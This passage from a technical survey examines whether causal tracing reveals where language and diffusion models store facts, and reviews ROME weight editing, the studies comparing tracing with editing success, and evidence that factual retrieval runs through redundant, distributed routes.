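The single site may appear only when a model uses one CLIP encoder by itself. T5 is a text encoder whose tokens can attend in both directions, so words after the subject can carry information about it. This fits the idea that left-to-right attention makes the last subject token special. But both of SD-XL's encoders are CLIP models, so attention direction does not explain why it lacks the site too. Having two encoders may itself matter, because when a state is repaired in one, the other still sends the UNet a damaged caption.

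The 2024 study therefore used a different intervention, LocoGen. It gives a few adjacent cross-attention layers a different caption, such as "a house in the style of a painting", while the rest receive the original, which names Van Gogh. If Van Gogh's style disappears from the image, those layers control it. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, cross-attention layers 8 and 9 controlled style, and layers 6 and 7 controlled objects and facts, such as who the British monarch is. In SD-XL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, style depended on layers 45 to 47 and objects on layers 15 to 19.

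Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures from the normal and altered models and confirmed the intended change in 92.6% of cases. DeepFloyd was an exception because its controlling layers depended on the caption, starting at layer 6 for the British monarch and layer 12 for the US president.

The two experiments test different things, so these results don't necessarily contradict the earlier trace, in which most cross-attention layers had little effect. Causal tracing repairs one layer while all the others still receive a noisy caption. LocoGen instead changes the caption for a few layers and leaves it intact for the rest. A layer could be necessary for the style without being able to restore it alone. The 2024 study calls its result a direct effect, but the altered outputs still pass through all the later layers, so in Pearl's terms it is closer to a path-specific effect.

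### Diffusion transformers

Many newer generators replace the UNet with a transformer. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, studied three of them, PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA. They did not use causal tracing. For each block, they measured how much the subject's tokens contribute to the picture through attention. With $a_{ij}^h$ for the attention that image token $i$ gives to caption token $j$ in head $h$, and $v_j^h W_o^h$ for what the head would pass on from that caption token, the contribution is

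$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\| \sum_h a_{ij}^h\, v_j^h W_o^h \Big\|.$$

They averaged each block's contribution over the image tokens, several captions and several random starts, then selected the blocks with the highest values. A high contribution does not prove that a block matters, so they tested the selected blocks by giving them a neutral caption, for example with "a character" in place of "the Batman", and checking whether Batman disappeared from the picture.

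The results varied by model and by subject. The important blocks formed a narrow group in SANA, which has ten blocks, but were more spread out in PixArt-α. Replacing the caption in four of PixArt-α's 28 blocks removed the recognizable style of about 80% of the artists. Removing Picasso's style typically required replacing it in six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's in about twelve. In FLUX, the same intervention removed famous people, places and copyrighted characters more easily than animals.

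Zarei and colleagues also searched every group of six adjacent blocks in PixArt-α. The best group lowered the similarity score by 0.0232, compared with 0.0194 for the blocks chosen by attention. The attention measure therefore found a good set, though not the best one, with about one twenty-eighth of the computation. Neither experiment restores clean states in a corrupted run, so they do not show whether these models have anything like the early site.

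### What the change of measure allows

Similarity scores cannot be read as probabilities, because a small difference can separate pictures with a style from pictures without it. In an editing test from the 2023 study, pictures drawn for 50 artists scored 0.29 against the artists' names before the edit and 0.21 after the edit removed their styles, a difference of 0.08 on a scale that in principle runs to 1.

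The score also covers the whole caption. Suppose a picture of an apple in a room scores 0.30, and noise on "apple" lowers the score to 0.26 because the room is still there. A picture of a house in Van Gogh's style also scores 0.30, falls to 0.22 under noise and returns to 0.26 after a restoration. Both scores are now 0.26, although the second has recovered half its loss and the first has recovered none. Normalized effects would separate the two cases. The 2023 study applies its threshold to the restored score itself, so "only one causal state" means that only one state passed the threshold, and the others may still have had an effect.

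Another problem is that CLIP supplies both Stable Diffusion's text encoder and the score, so a picture could match its caption better by CLIP's measure than in a person's judgment. The human ratings used to set the threshold reduce this risk, but they cover only ten captions for each attribute. Zarei and colleagues also used LLaVA to check whether the subject appeared in the picture. LLaVA's probability of answering "yes" would be closer to the measure used for language models, but it would add LLaVA's own errors.

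The site's location in Stable Diffusion's text encoder can be compared with the language results. In both cases, the network reads from left to right and the subject's last token stands out. Effect sizes cannot be compared, and neither can the UNet's layers, which have no counterpart in a language model and run again at every denoising step.

Studies of question-answering models use the same measures as studies of language models, so their results are easier to compare, but the tasks often differ. Naming the colour of an animal or choosing between "happy" and "angry" requires no stored fact about a particular subject. The closest comparison is between LLaVA and LLaMA, because Basu and colleagues gave them related factual questions and measured the answer's probability in both. A better test would be to ask LLaVA about the Space Needle once by name and once by picture, swap the name or picture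 for that of another landmark, and restore the same number of layers each time.

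## Does the traced site show where a fact is stored or where to edit it?

The traced site is only a loose guide to where a fact is stored or where to edit it. On average across many facts, edits to a model's weights work best near the traced site, but the trace of an individual fact barely predicts where editing that fact will succeed. A successful edit doesn't prove that the edited weights stored the fact, because edits also succeed in layers where tracing shows little effect.

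### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng and colleagues followed their traces with an edit to the weights themselves, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which overwrites a fact by changing the second matrix $W$ of one MLP module. This matrix turns the module's long inner vector (the key) into its output (the value). To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME averages the inner vector at the last subject token over 50 short random texts that end in the name, which gives the key $k_*$. It then uses gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Paris" when the module outputs it at that token, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

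$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*},$$

where $C$ is the uncentred covariance of the keys, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, while keys that have little in common with $k_*$ produce almost the same output as before.

The edits generalized beyond the exact prompts used to make them. Over 7,500 test facts in GPT-2 XL, the new object became more likely than the old one in 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of their rewordings. For similar subjects that should not change, the old object remained more likely in 75.4% of prompts, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 87.9% on rewordings but only 40.4% on similar subjects. The edits work in only one direction. Changing where the Space Needle is does not change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

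To compare ROME with the traces, Meng and colleagues applied it at many combinations of layer and token. Edits generalized best at the last subject token in the 18th layer (layer 17, counting from 0), the same position as the MLP window with the largest effect in the traces. The researchers took this match as evidence that they understood both where the model stores facts and how.

The average tracing effect can peak at the layer where edits work best on average, even if the two are unrelated for individual facts. Suppose half of all facts trace to layer 14 and half to layer 20, while every fact is easiest to edit at layer 17. With ten-layer windows, the average trace could also peak near layer 17, although no fact traces to the layer where it is easiest to edit.

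### The test fact by fact

Hase and colleagues looked for that link in GPT-J, using the 652 facts whose tracing peaks they had found to be widely spread. They used ROME to edit each fact at each of nine layers, from the first to the last, trying each time to make the model predict a false object. The rewrite score is the share of the possible gain in that object's probability that an edit achieves. Raising the probability from 2% to 90%, for example, gains 88 of a possible 98 points, for a score of 0.90. They compared each score with the fact's normalized tracing effect at the same layer, using the largest effect at any token.

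At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so facts with a stronger tracing effect at that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, the correlation should be positive.

They also fitted regressions to see how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explains:

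| Predictors | Variance explained |
| --- | --- |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Edited layer | 94.7% |
| Edited layer and tracing effect | 94.8% |

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the choice of layer matters less than the middle row suggests. Nearly all the variance that the layer explains must therefore come from edits failing at the last layer. Tracing also had little left to predict, since almost all edits at the other layers worked.

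Other measures of success leave more variance for tracing to explain. For rewordings of the edited prompt, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in ROME's scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. This is probably the fairer test, because Meng and colleagues based their argument on generalization, but tracing still contributes little.

The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset of questions, with ten-layer windows and with effects measured only at the last subject token. Tracing added only 0.2 points to the variance explained for the 74 facts with concentrated traces, where a better match might be expected.

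Part of the problem may be that the peak layer for a single fact changes with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring and editing facts in transformers, traced three wordings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The peak was at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". An edit has to work for all three wordings, so these traces don't show which layer to edit. Three prompts are too few to generalize from, but this kind of instability would weaken any measured correlation between tracing and editing, even if the two were related.

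### Editing tasks that resemble tracing more closely

Inserting a false fact is a different task from restoring a true one, as causal tracing does, so Hase and colleagues designed four more editing tasks, some much closer to causal tracing. They tried each task with ROME, with MEMIT applied across five layers, and with fine-tuning of one layer or five. They then measured how much the tracing effect improved predictions of editing success over those based on the layer alone.

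| Task | Goal of the edit | Most that tracing added with any method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error injection (the original task) | Make a false object likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Bring back the answer the model gave for the noised subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make the correct object unlikely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make the correct object even more likely | 1.1 points |
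| Fact forcing | Make the correct object likely although the subject is noised | 3.2 points |

The fact erasure result is the most surprising, since knowing where a fact is stored ought to help most with deleting it. Fact forcing has no practical use, but it has the same input and goal as causal tracing. Even there, in the best case, the layer alone explained 63.4% of the variance and adding the tracing results raised this to 66.6%, so tracing explained less than a tenth of the remaining variance.

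Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing provide different information. Tracing shows which states carry information about a fact during a run, while editing shows where changing the weights can best alter the answer. On this view, neither a mismatch between the traced site and the best editing site nor a successful edit is evidence for or against the traces.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" still credits tracing with revealing the role of early and middle MLP modules at the last subject token, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token. The paper adds that nobody had tested this advantage fact by fact, and that it may also depend on which layer is edited.

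### How an edit can work where the fact is not stored

A strong enough addition to the running sum in one layer might override what several others contributed. In Hase and colleagues' account, many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle MLP module could hold any fact. If this conjecture is right, we should expect a weak link between tracing and editing. But ROME's rewrites in GPT-J also succeeded at layers 1 and 25, far outside the middle range, so a successful rewrite at layer 6 does not show that layer 6 is special.

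Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a more exact account of how this can happen. An MLP's second matrix shortens its input, in GPT-2 XL from 6,400 numbers to 1,600, so it must erase at least 4,800 dimensions completely. Let $u$ be a direction of unit length that the matrix erases, and suppose the inner vectors for two prompts, $x_A$ and $x_B$, differ by an amount $d$ along it. Let $w$ be a direction at right angles to $u$ that could change the answer but has the same value in both prompts. Neither direction normally explains why the two answers differ. Now copy from prompt A to prompt B only the component along $v = (u+w)/\sqrt{2}$. This adds

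$$\big(v\cdot x_A - v\cdot x_B\big)\,v = \frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\,v = \frac{d}{2}\,(u + w).$$

The matrix erases $u$ and passes on $w$, so the answer can change through a pathway that was dormant in both prompts. Makelov and colleagues show that copying along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit of the matrix. An edit like ROME's can therefore work whether or not the matrix stored the fact. They show that this is possible, but not that most ROME edits work this way.

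A case outside factual recall shows that a successful edit at a chosen site can be misleading about where a behavior is located. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple correction to these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of correction at random heads often had no noticeable effect. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads did about as well as the chosen ones, and both nearly matched training the output matrices of all the attention modules. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were as effective on their own.

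ROME also optimizes its edit, using gradient descent to choose $v_*$. The analogy is incomplete, because location still affected how well ROME's edits generalized in GPT-2 XL. Wang and Veitch's experiment still shows that an edit is evidence for a location only if it works better than equally well-optimized edits elsewhere.

### Where edits work best

If the layer matters more than the individual fact, one layer should work for nearly all facts. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tested this in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B using a refined version of ROME. They edited each fact at every layer, then compared results at that fact's best layer with results at the single layer that did best overall. On CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, accuracy on the edited prompt was 100% with each fact's best layer and 98.7% with the shared layer.

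The gap was larger on WikiBio, a harder dataset, where they also report accuracy for layers chosen by causal tracing:

| Choice of layer | GPT-2 XL | Gemma3-12B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best layer for each fact | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| Best shared layer | 82.6% | 85.4% |
| Layer chosen by causal tracing | 68.9% | 68.2% |

The first two rows have an advantage because the layer was chosen using the test results. But Datta and colleagues found that a shared layer chosen on other data usually did well too. Earlier doubts about tracing as a guide to editing concerned GPT-J, and their results extend those doubts to a much newer model.

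Results are similar in masked-diffusion models. Park and Jo edited 500 facts at once with MEMIT, moving a window of four layers through each model. In LLaDA and Dream, edits worked best at the last subject token in the early to middle layers, a range that partly overlaps the traced site. Across layers, the rank correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in layers above those where tracing effects had faded.

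The best token to edit can also differ from the token where the trace peaks. In DiffuGPT-m, the trace peaks at the first subject token, but edits worked best at the last one, where 91% succeeded, compared with 62% at the first. Park and Jo chose their editing layers by direct measurement.

Location may still matter for editing. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compared ways of choosing which parts of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to fine-tune when changing a set of facts. For facts about athletes, they trained small classifiers to read the athlete's sport from the activations at each layer. They then selected the MLP modules in the layers where accuracy rose fastest, which is where the model seems to look up the sport. For CounterFact, they looked for MLP modules that feed the later components that turn a looked-up fact into an answer.

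Edits confined to these lookup modules held up better when the question was asked as multiple choice. They also resisted relearning. Models retrained on the true answers to half of the edited facts recovered fewer of the other half. Edits guided by causal tracing and related methods often did no better than changing the whole model, or did worse. Guo, Syed and colleagues suggest that methods which measure only the final answer tend to pick out components that extract and format it, so the underlying information stays in place. Their result supports the idea that MLP modules look up facts about the subject, but it is also another reason to doubt that causal tracing finds the right ones.

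### Sufficient, necessary or stored

Restoring a clean state in a corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to recover the answer. To test whether the model needs the state, an experimenter has to do the reverse and put a corrupted state into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together.

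Suppose random words replace both "Nobel" and "Peace". Restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize", but restoring only the head's output does not, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". In the reverse experiment, corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the answer. Restoration therefore finds only the last step, because that step's clean output already reflects the earlier ones. The layer-15 peak in GPT-2 XL may likewise show only the last of several steps.

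The opposite problem arises when either of two components can produce the answer. Restoring either one recovers the answer, so both look important, but either can be removed without harm. Real models have such backups. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, other components made up for about 70% of the effect lost when one was disabled.

To test necessity, Hase and colleagues also set MLP outputs to zero in clean runs and measured how much of the correct answer's probability was lost. This loss was just as unrelated to where ROME succeeded as the causal tracing effect was.

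A state can be both sufficient and necessary for recalling a fact without being where the fact is stored. For example, restoring all of the subject's clean embeddings recovers the answer completely, and destroying them usually removes it, but nobody concludes that the embeddings of "Space Needle" contain the word "Seattle". The embeddings identify the subject, and later weights may supply the city. A hidden state at the early site could similarly be an intermediate step between identifying the subject and producing the answer.

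### More than one route to a fact

In June 2026, Hochman and colleagues argued that factual retrieval is redundant, distributed and non-contiguous, and that the common view that facts are stored in specific MLP layers is simplistic and misleading. Their evidence is the swapping experiment on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which searched for a small set of layers that must process the real subject.

Take the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German". The researchers first find the earliest layer after which Merkel's tokens need no further processing, say layer 9. They then feed Merkel's embeddings directly into a higher layer, while every skipped layer receives activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answers "German", it did not need the skipped layers. In their illustration, a jump to layer 5 fails and a jump to layer 4 works. The search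 then looks for the longest jump that works from layer 4, and repeats this step until it reaches layer 9. A second search, which can end at any layer, looks for a backup set of layers.

These are the averages for each model, leaving out the embedding, which the paper counts as a step:

| | LLaMA, first set | LLaMA, backup set | Qwen, first set | Qwen, backup set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers used | 4.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 | 9.5 |
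| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

The second search found a different set for 80.1% of facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts in each model, Hochman and colleagues could also join the beginning of one set to the end of the other and still get the right answer.

"Distributed" is the best supported of the three claims, since most facts needed several layers. It is also the easiest to reconcile with the localized factual association hypothesis, which already included several MLP modules adding their outputs together. It does rule out a single layer being sufficient for a typical fact.

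The gaps are more substantial in Qwen than in LLaMA. LLaMA's first set was unbroken for two-thirds of facts, so it looks much like a block of adjacent layers at the start of the model.

Redundancy is the most serious challenge to localization, because a fact with two working routes has no single location. But the backup route appears only when an experimenter forces the model to use it. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the model may never use these deeper layers to recall the fact in an ordinary run, and they may be remnants of training. However, the search could easily miss further routes, because it tries only the longest jump at each step.

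The experiment also leaves much of the original hypothesis untested. It keeps or skips whole layers, so it cannot separate MLP modules from attention, and it changes all the subject's tokens together, so it cannot show whether the last one is special. But it casts doubt on the idea that the subject's state simply collects the answer for later use. In half of LLaMA's first sets and 64% of Qwen's, at least one layer also had to pass information about the subject directly to later tokens. About 15% of all sets needed this from the first layer, where the model can hardly have retrieved the answer yet.

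Hochman and colleagues suggest that their results explain the mismatch between tracing and editing. In their account, an edit succeeds when it changes a step the computation needs, wherever the knowledge is stored, but they did not edit any weights to test this. Redundancy alone, however, would predict that changing one layer often leaves a backup route free to produce the old answer. ROME rarely fails this way on the edited prompt, perhaps because it searches for a value strong enough to outweigh the other layers' contributions. Repeating Hochman and colleagues' search on edited models would show whether the old route survives the edit.
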